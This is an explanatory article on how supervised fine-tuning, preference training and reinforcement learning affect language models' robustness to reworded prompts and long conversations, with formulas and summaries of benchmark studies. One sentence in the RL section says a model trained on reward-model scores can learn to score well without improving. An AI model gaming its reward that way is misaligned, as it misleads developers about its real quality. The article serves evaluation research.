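# How training method affects language models' stability under changed prompts and in long conversations

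## The training methods and the two kinds of stability

Developers build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and post-training teaches it to answer requests. Post-training can use demonstrations, which show the model what to write, or rewards and preferences, which score finished responses. Two models that do equally well on their training prompts can still behave very differently when someone rewords a request or spreads it over several turns of conversation. Researchers compare training methods on two kinds of stability, stability under changed prompts and stability over long conversations.

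*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure under a changed prompt. The researchers trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on demonstrations of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Every training prompt named the moves "up, down, left, right", and the models solved more than 90% of the puzzles under that wording. When a test prompt required the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the models kept writing the old words and solved none.

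Models fail differently in conversations. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and provides the facts one at a time: six weeks, two sessions a week, two hours each. Before the user gives a price, the model guesses at the missing details and works out what John would pay if insurance covered 80% of the bill. When the user then says that the therapy costs $125 an hour, the model correctly calculates $3,000 for 24 hours, but it subtracts 80% for insurance the user never mentioned and answers $600. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across the 15 models tested, which guessed at missing details early and then relied too much on the answers built on those guesses.

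### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example responses, token by token. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^*$ is the example response to it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, which gives every possible next token a probability. Each token in the example adds to the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $D$.

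No term in this formula measures whether a response is correct. The loss treats every example as right, and a good answer worded differently from the example can have as high a loss as a bad one. The model also generates no text of its own during training.

Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce responses and not to predict users' messages. For training on conversations, the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two options. The loss can cover only the assistant's final reply or all of its replies. With the second option, the model also learns to imitate any poor early replies in the training conversations.

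Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the SFT loss but changes where the examples come from. The developer samples many responses per prompt from the model itself (10 to 30 or more is common, according to Lambert), scores them with a checking program or a learned scorer, keeps the best or the correct ones, and runs ordinary SFT on them. The responses can also come from another model, which amounts to copying a teacher. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets by sampling up to 128 responses per mathematics question, either from a larger model or from a reward-trained version of the model they were about to tune, and keeping one correct response for each question.

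### Learning from rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own sampled responses and raises the probability of those that score well. The usual objective, which training pushes up, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of $r$ over responses $y$ that the current model writes to sampled prompts. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before RL. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' distributions over responses are, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that difference is penalized. Some runs drop the penalty, as Lin and colleagues do by setting $\beta$ to zero.

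The expectation in SFT is over responses from the dataset, while the expectation in RL is over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$, so in RL the training data change as the model changes.

The reward can come from people or from a program. In RL from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If two responses score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model's probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. This suits qualities such as clarity and tone, which no program can check, but the scores only approximate what people want, and a model can learn to score well without getting better. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program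 that checks the response. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the program returns 1 if it finds 77 in the answer and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, unit tests check the code.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and judges each against the rest of its group. The result is the response's advantage:

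$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the therapy question four times, with $3,000, $600, $1,500 and $250. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, about $+1.73$, and each wrong one gets about $-0.58$. GRPO applies each response's advantage to all of its tokens, raising the probability of the tokens in the $3,000 answer and lowering the probability of those in the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push any probability far from its value at the time of sampling. PPO, an older method, uses the same clipping but trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average.

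If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have received only $+0.58$ and the wrong one $-1.73$, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that never succeeds therefore cannot start learning this way. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem and gave their models ten steps of SFT before GRPO. An "RL model" in a published comparison has often been trained with SFT first.

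Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, as RL from human feedback does, but skips both the reward model and the sampling. Each training item holds a prompt, a better response $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

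Each fraction compares the response's current probability with its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the better response's fraction grows relative to the worse one's. It can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one drops further, and Lambert reports that this happens. The lost probability then goes to responses that are not in the data.

| Method | Who writes the training responses | What judges them | Role of bad responses |
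|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Nothing during training | None |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model, before training | A checker or reward model, as a filter | Filter discards them |
| DPO | Usually a fixed set from various models | A person or model picks the better of two | Loss pushes them down relative to the better one |
| RL from human feedback | The model, during training | A reward model | Low scores push them down |
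| RLVR | The model, during training | A program | Low scores push them down |

The second column distinguishes on-policy from off-policy data. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model. Responses by people, other models or an earlier version of the same model are off-policy. In practice, the distinction is less clear. RL systems often take several training steps on one batch of samples, so the later steps use slightly stale data. A rejection-sampled dataset starts out on-policy but becomes less so as training changes the model. DPO normally uses previously collected preference pairs, though online variants generate new ones during training.

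### Three differences that travel together

When GRPO beats SFT in an experiment, the training data may explain part of the difference, because the two models usually differ in who wrote their training responses and sometimes in how many they saw. Chen and colleagues compare SFT, DPO and GRPO more carefully than many studies do, using the same kind of multi-turn conversations for all three. But their SFT and DPO runs learn from a fixed set of correct replies, originally given to the single-turn version of each question, while GRPO learns from whatever the model produces in the conversation itself. A difference in scores between GRPO and the other two therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the data. The number of responses can also affect a comparison, since in the standard setup that Hou and colleagues examined, RL draws eight responses per question and SFT sees one.

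Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is useful here because it applies the SFT loss to the model's own responses. Comparing it with SFT on a teacher's answers tests whether it matters who wrote the responses, since both use the same loss. A comparison with GRPO is a better but imperfect test of the objective's effect, because GRPO also draws new samples during training and learns from wrong ones.

The variety of the training prompts is separate from the choice of training method. Both SFT and RL can use a thousand phrasings of an instruction or a single prompt template, meaning fixed wording around the part that changes from example to example. Lin and colleagues kept the SFT loss and varied only the wording of the prompts, and the failure with renamed moves mostly went away. An experiment that compares one SFT run with one RL run, both on a single template, cannot detect the effect of prompt variety.

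Most direct comparisons of training methods use open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Applying their results to the largest commercial models, or to advice and open-ended writing, is mostly extrapolation.

### Changes to ignore and changes to obey

"Stability" is a slightly misleading word, because a robust model should ignore changes in a prompt's wording or format but respond to changes in its content. Paraphrasing a request, turning a paragraph into a bulleted list, or putting "Q:" in front of the question doesn't change what is being asked, so the answer should stay the same. A new rule or a correction changes what the right answer is, so the response should change too.

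A bad model can score well on a test of only one of these abilities. For example, a model that gave the same reply to everything would pass any paraphrase test. One that rewrote its answer after every remark from the user would look excellent at taking corrections, but it would also change its answer in response to small talk.

Both failures at the start of this section are failures to obey instructions. The Sokoban case is mixed, however, because renaming "up" to "1" changes the word for the best move but not the move itself, so the model should keep its plan and use the new word. Lin and colleagues also used a card game in which the changed prompt alters the solution itself. The player combines the values of four cards to make 24, and the test prompt says that jacks, queens and kings now count as 5 instead of 10, which makes the old sum wrong.

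In a conversation, a model usually has to meet both demands at once. Laban and colleagues designed a test, the sharded conversation, in which the model receives a complete request in pieces, one per turn. Together the pieces contain the same information as the original request, so the model's final answer should match the one it would give if it received the full request at once. But the model should also revise what it has worked out so far as each new piece arrives.

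Chen and colleagues distinguish these added facts from corrections, where the user begins with a complete but partly wrong problem and then fixes the errors one by one. A model can handle added facts by waiting to answer until it has them all. That strategy fails for corrections, since the model has already answered a question that looked complete. It needs a way to identify which parts of its earlier work still hold. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how closely final answers followed the reply just before them. The ratings were almost the same for conversations that ended correctly and those that did not, which suggests that the models carried their earlier reasoning forward whether or not it was sound.

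### The views in dispute

The best-known position is that RL generalizes better than SFT, because a model trained on rewards learns a rule it can apply to new prompts, while a model trained with SFT memorizes the surface of its examples. Lin and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues, reply that the result depends on the data, and that SFT on sufficiently varied or plentiful responses can match or beat RL. Others point out that reward-trained models can be brittle too, and even in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, an RL-trained model's score fell from 90% to between 55% and 76% when the Sokoban moves were renamed. The tests may also exaggerate the instability, because scripted users and artificial rewordings differ from ordinary use, although Laban and colleagues expect that their own simulation understates it.

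## Measuring stability under changed prompts

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model the same test questions under several prompts that ask for the same thing, then comparing the scores. The result depends on which prompts they choose, how they grade responses and how they summarize the scores. A poor choice can make a stable model look unstable or hide a real weakness.

### Averages, spreads and worst cases

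Suppose a model scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ on a test set under $n$ prompts, with mean $\bar s$. The simplest measures of sensitivity are the standard deviation and the spread:

$$\mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(s_i-\bar s)^2}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{spread}=\max_i s_i-\min_i s_i$$

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean, and the spread is the gap between the best prompt and the worst. A third option is to report the worst score itself. Two invented models show how much the choice matters:

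| | Scores on five prompts | Mean | SD | Spread | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 0.66, 0.65, 0.65, 0.64, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Model A's mean score is 0.05 higher, but Model B's worst score is 0.08 higher. A developer who controls the prompt can use the first prompt and get 0.80 from Model A, while one whose users write their own prompts may prefer Model B. A study that used only one prompt would find Model A better with any of the first three prompts and Model B better with either of the last two.

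The standard deviation and the spread don't reflect how good the scores are, so a model that scored 0.10 on every prompt would look perfectly stable. The spread also depends on the number of prompts, because adding a prompt can widen it but never narrow it.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the spread, the difference in performance between the best and worst prompt formats, as a measure of sensitivity to formatting. They changed only details such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, but testing hundreds on every question takes a lot of computation, so their tool,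 FormatSpread, tests formats on small batches of questions. It uses half its evaluations to search for the best format and the other half to search for the worst.

Early work, on models that are now obsolete, established that one prompt is a poor basis for ranking models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one prompt format, the other model led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study by Mizrahi and colleagues, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrases also changed the ranking. The problem persists in newer models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single kind of change, such as adding typos, altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases.

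Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took the worst case separately for each query $x$ in the test set $D$:

$$\mathrm{worst}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min_i s(x,p_i)$$

"On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models" tested models on open-ended requests, each worded in eleven ways. A GPT-4 model estimated how likely each response was to beat a reference response. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all the wordings, 9.4% over only the worst wording of each request, and 54.9% over only the best.

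This is a harsher test than finding the worst single template, because each request can have a different worst wording. It can also mistake random variation for sensitivity to wording. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly however the question was worded, then over eleven attempts per question its worst-case score would be almost 0 and its best-case score almost 1. Where responses or scores vary at random, the measure needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt.

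### Answers that flip on single questions

Scores for a whole test set can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model taking a two-question test gets only question 1 right under one prompt and only question 2 right under another. It scores 0.5 under both prompts, so the spread is zero even though both results changed.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, avoid this problem by comparing prompts one question at a time. For each question, they take every pair of prompts and average the difference in the result:

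$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $Y(p)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality score between 0 and 1 for open-ended tasks. The PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all questions. It would be 1 in the two-question example. If a model answers a question correctly under 11 of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs of prompts give different results and $S$ is 0.17. With nine correct answers, 27 pairs differ and $S$ is 0.41. Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model robust if its PromptSensiScore is below 0.1.

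A question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the score, just like one it always gets right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o scored 0.15 with an average accuracy of 80%, while Llama3-70B-Instruct scored 0.07 with 71%. The Llama model looked more stable because it tended to fail its hard problems under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved a hard problem under some prompts and not others.

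High accuracy also limits the score. If a model answers a question correctly under a fraction $q$ of the prompts, then $S=\frac{2n}{n-1}\,q(1-q)$. With 12 prompts, the average score can reach 0.55 for a model that is right half the time, but it cannot exceed 0.20 for one that is right 90% of the time. Training that raises accuracy can therefore lower the PromptSensiScore even if the remaining hard questions are as sensitive to wording as before.

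Romanou and colleagues adjust for this by dividing by the total variation in the results. If $q_x$ is the fraction of prompts under which the model gets question $x$ right, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_x(q_x)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[q_x(1-q_x)\big]$$

The first term is variation between questions, which differ in difficulty. The second is variation between prompts for the same question, and its share of the total is the brittleness score. The score was about half for most of the open models tested and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. Each prompt was run only once, so these figures include any randomness in the responses and are upper bounds. The score can also mislead because it rises when the questions are closer in difficulty, even if answers flip no more often.

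### Comparing probabilities

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that needs no correct answers. They point out that accuracy-based measures treat a model that repeats one wrong answer the same as a model that gives a new wrong answer for every wording. POSIX instead measures how much the probability of a response changes when another wording replaces the prompt:

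$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

The $x_i$ are $N$ wordings of one request, $y_j$ is the model's response to wording $x_j$, and $L_j$ is its length in tokens. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all requests in a dataset.

For example, suppose a model answers "B" to both wordings of a multiple-choice question, with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. Both comparisons give $|\log 0.6-\log 0.9|$, so $\psi$ is 0.41. Every accuracy-based measure would be zero because the answer never changed. The change in probability can still matter, since a slightly larger drop might have changed the answer.

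POSIX doesn't measure correctness, so researchers have to report accuracy separately. It requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of prompt wordings. It can also rise when two replies say the same thing in different words. This matters for comparing training methods, because a model that concentrates its probability on a few phrasings gives every other phrasing a very low probability, which can raise its POSIX value.

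Results also depend heavily on how the prompt is changed. For the Llama-3-8B base model, Chatterjee and colleagues measured scores of 1.11 for new templates and 0.11 for paraphrases on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On open-ended requests, the score was higher for paraphrases (0.25) than for templates (0.15).

### Building a set of equivalent prompts

Format is the easiest part of a prompt to change without changing its meaning. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that divides a prompt into labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after each label, and the spacing between fields. It generates new formats by changing the punctuation, spacing and capitals but not the words, so the meaning stays the same. Real users' prompts vary in far more than these features.

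Paraphrases cover more of that variety. Zhuo and colleagues wrote 12 templates by hand for each test with a known answer, in four styles that included role-play and emotional appeals. Most researchers have a language model write the paraphrases. Cao and colleagues did too, then reviewed and revised every one. Machine paraphrases may be unusually easy to understand. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of eight models by at most 1.2 points on average, while the most harmful word-level changes, such as typos, lowered all eight models' scores by 6 to 10 points. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have standardized the language and made the questions easier.

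Template collections are another source of varied prompts. In *PromptSource*, Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022) collected about 2,000 reviewed templates for roughly 170 datasets. They encouraged contributors to write five to ten templates per dataset, partly so that researchers could test whether varied wording in training makes models more robust to new wording. But templates for the same dataset are not always paraphrases. One may ask the model to answer a question about a passage, while another supplies the answer and asks for the question, so comparing their scores would compare two different tasks. Contributors record whether each template keeps the dataset's original task, so researchers can filter out those that don't.

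People need to check the final set because automatic tests can miss a change in meaning. Zhuo and colleagues had two GPT-4 models rewrite open-ended requests, then corrected the rewrites by hand. Annotators judged that only 88% to 92% of the sampled pairs had the same meaning, although an automatic similarity score was at least 0.93 for every set. If one pair in ten differs in meaning, a model that changes its answer on 10% of requests may be responding correctly.

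Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, report a worse error in an earlier version of their benchmark. One template reversed which answer meant "correct", which inflated the measured disagreement for every model. They now print all their templates so readers can check them, but no independent person has rated whether the current pairs are equivalent. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check samples of their riskiest changes and a language model check samples of all their changes. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept the information needed to answer, though a changed prompt can keep that information and still differ in meaning.

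### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A scoring program that accepts answers in only one form can mark a correct answer as wrong, which looks like prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models, using 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. Some of their multiple-choice templates label the options with letters and others with numbers, and some require the answer to be given in a particular sentence.

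Evaluators usually score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option, without reading a full reply. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual program counts words shared with the correct answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the correct answer is "50 years". Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with an LLM judge, a language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates under the conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

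They also measured how far the ranking of the models changed between templates, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under two templates. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four gives 0.8. The correlation for the four open models on ARC-Challenge, averaged over all pairs of templates, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

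| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations in the first three rows are for the four open models. The last column comes from human annotators, who graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

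The improvement is largest on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rankings still change a lot. The judge made almost no difference on MATH, where the conventional program already recognizes equivalent expressions. This supports the argument, because there was little scoring error for the judge to remove. Hua and colleagues also retested two older models and found much less variation with the judge, so the change isn't just a result of newer models being more stable.

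The human grades are evidence against the broader claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artifact. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, with no scoring program involved. Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard, because a single different result breaks it. Still, the grades show that a model's average accuracy can be stable even when many of its individual results change with the template.

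Using a language model as the scorer raises another problem, because the judge has a prompt too. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two wordings of the instruction. Their score is the proportion of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both. Since a judge can also disagree with itself when the prompt is identical, they subtract its agreement on repeated prompts:

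$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS}=\mathrm{JSS}_{\mathrm{reworded}}-\mathrm{JSS}_{\mathrm{repeated}}$$

Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same rating for a summary's coherence 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating coherence, 5.7 for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The judges rated coherence on a five-point scale, and merging the ratings into "high" and "low" cut the average loss to 7.4 percentage points. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same company, only the losses for rating coherence and judging truth were clearly larger than 2 percentage points, the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful.

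These results don't overturn the ARC-Challenge finding. The judge in that experiment was given the correct answer, which leaves less room for interpretation than any of the four tasks in *JudgeSense*. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a second judge, and their main judge mostly agreed with the human annotators, though less so on NarrativeQA. But they didn't vary the wording of the judge's instructions. An LLM judge seems reasonable for scoring answers against a known reference, but less reliable for rating open-ended writing.

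### What a fair comparison of training methods needs

Two published models usually differ in size, pretraining and data as well as in post-training, so comparing their prompt sensitivity reveals little about the effects of SFT or RL. A fair comparison requires applying each method to the same base model and measuring that model's sensitivity before post-training. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether a method reduced sensitivity or the base model was already robust.

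*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful comparison of POSIX before and after fine-tuning five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. However, the paper measures POSIX on variants of requests from Alpaca-Cleaned, one of the training datasets, so the results for models trained on that dataset don't show how those models handle unfamiliar requests.

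The test prompts should not appear in the training data, and ideally some should differ in kind from the training prompts. For example, paraphrases that kept the original move names could have missed the Sokoban failure that Lin and colleagues found. Researchers should test all methods on the same prompts and choose those prompts before seeing any results. Cao and colleagues found that the worst wording of a request usually differs between models, even within the Llama family, so prompts chosen because an SFT model fails on them would bias the comparison against SFT.

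Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the spread varies by 0.03 between two runs of the same method, a difference of 0.02 between SFT and RL is weak evidence. Researchers who sample responses at random should also repeat identical prompts, because training can change how random a model's responses are. Even after subtracting that randomness, a less consistent model can appear less affected by rewording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku as a judge inside an agent program, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the further drop caused by rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. Its agreement across wordings also fell, so the drop shrank because the judge agreed with itself less to begin with. Results should therefore include both self-agreement and the drop from rewording, along with accuracy.

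A comparison of training methods needs more than one scoring rule. SFT teaches a model the answer format of its examples, so a strict scoring program may rate it above an equally correct model that words its answers more freely. In one product search experiment, the conclusion about SFT reversed between free generation and forced choice. If two methods rank in the same order under a strict program, an LLM judge and a sample of human grades, the scoring rule is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

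## Measuring stability over many turns

In a conversation, each of the model's replies becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so two conversations about the same task can diverge after a single turn. A wrong final answer could come from a hard task, a missing fact or an early mistake. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers give a model the same task both in one message and spread over several, then compare the scores.

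### How a sharded conversation works

Laban and colleagues built their sharded conversations from requests in existing single-turn benchmarks. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The question is how long he needs to get 60. The first piece, or shard, asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four shards give his opponent (his sister), his building rate, his target and the melting rate. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will probably give three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

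The first shard has to state the overall goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. Each shard should hold a single fact, with as little rewording as possible. GPT-4o proposes the split and rewrites the pieces as conversational messages. To check that nothing was lost, the researchers run each request ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of shards and ten times as a shuffled list. They keep a request only if both lists reach at least 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers then review every remaining request by hand.

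GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, simulates the user. Its input includes the whole request and the conversation so far. It picks the shard that fits best (for example, the one that answers the tested model's last question) and rewords it lightly, revealing at most one shard per turn. The tested model gets background such as a database's structure, but no warning that details are missing.

After each reply, another call to GPT-4o-mini classifies it as an attempted answer or something else, such as a question. An evaluator scores each attempted answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out, and it receives the score of its best answer. This rule favors the sharded conversations, since a single-turn run gets only one attempt. The researchers inspected 200 conversations and judged that errors by the helper models affected the result in about 2% of them.

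The study compares five ways of presenting the same information:

| Condition | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original request in one message | Baseline |
| Concat | All the shards as a list in one message | Shows whether splitting and rewording did any damage |
| Sharded | One shard per turn | Main test |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then a message restating every shard | Shows whether a reminder at the end repairs the damage |
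| Snowball | One new shard per turn, plus all the earlier ones | Shows whether constant reminders help |

### The 39% drop

The main experiment covered 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarizing documents with citations. It included ten runs per request in each of the first three conditions and produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were lower in sharded conversations than in the full condition for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task.

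Scores fell by an average of 39%. This is a relative loss, which the researchers calculated by dividing each sharded score by the full score, then averaging over tasks and models. In points, the average score fell from about 67 to 40. A figure caption in the 2025 preprint gives the drop as 35%, while the text beside it gives 39%. The preprint doesn't explain the difference, but the 35% is probably a mistake, because the results table works out to 39% and the caption in Laban and colleagues' published conference version also gives 39%.

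Models kept 95% of their score on average in the concat condition, so rewording explains little of the loss. The three weakest models kept 86% to 92%, which suggests that some of their loss came from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

Reminders recover only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 in the full condition, 59.1 in sharded conversations, 65.3 with snowball reminders and 76.6 with a recap. The recap recovered only about half of the loss, even though it also stated that the model's earlier answers were wrong.

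In a smaller experiment with 31 complex requests, most of the drop in GPT-4o's performance appeared as soon as the researchers split a request in two, and adding more turns had less effect. Performance on translation did not drop, probably because a model can translate each new pair of sentences without changing what it has already written. In the snowball problem, by contrast, a new fact can change the whole answer.

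In the Python and mathematics tasks, models scored lower when they attempted an answer early. Conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This correlation doesn't show that answering early lowers scores, because requests that lead a model to answer early may also be harder.

### Aptitude and unreliability

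A lower average could mean that the model has become worse at the task or that its results vary more between runs. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times and defined two measures on the set of scores $S$:

$$A=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S)\qquad\qquad U=\mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S)-\mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is a near-best score. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap between the near-best and near-worst scores. Here are two invented sets of ten runs on one request:

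| | Scores, sorted | Mean | 10th percentile | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 100 | 81.5 | 69 | 91 | 22 |
| Sharded | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 | 53 | 19 | 81 | 62 |

With ten scores and the usual interpolation, the 90th percentile lies a tenth of the way from the second-highest score to the highest. The 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. In this example, the 10th percentile falls by 50 points, 10 from lower aptitude and 40 from higher unreliability.

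Across the 15 real models, average aptitude fell from 76 to 65, and average unreliability rose from 24 to 50. The near-worst score, $A-U$, therefore dropped from 53 to 15. About 30% of that drop comes from lower aptitude and 70% from higher unreliability.

Lower aptitude and higher unreliability contribute more evenly to the drop in the average score. If the average lies midway between the near-best and near-worst scores, it equals $A-U/2$, which falls from 64 to 40, close to the actual fall from 67 to 40. Lower aptitude then accounts for about 12 points of the estimated drop and higher unreliability for about 13. Laban and colleagues call the loss of aptitude minor and attribute the drop mostly to unreliability, but that explanation fits the near-worst scores better than the average.

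Four of the six tasks are also pass/fail, which makes the two measures crude. If a model succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that request are both 100. A model that fell from ten successes to two would have the same aptitude score, although most people would say it had become much worse at the task.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, doesn't solve the problem. Reducing it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition, but in sharded conversations unreliability was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Models aren't perfectly deterministic even at that setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

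### Newer models

The machine learning conference ICLR gave the study one of its two Outstanding Paper awards in April 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledged concerns about its dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant. Later results mostly support those conclusions. The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Performance improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

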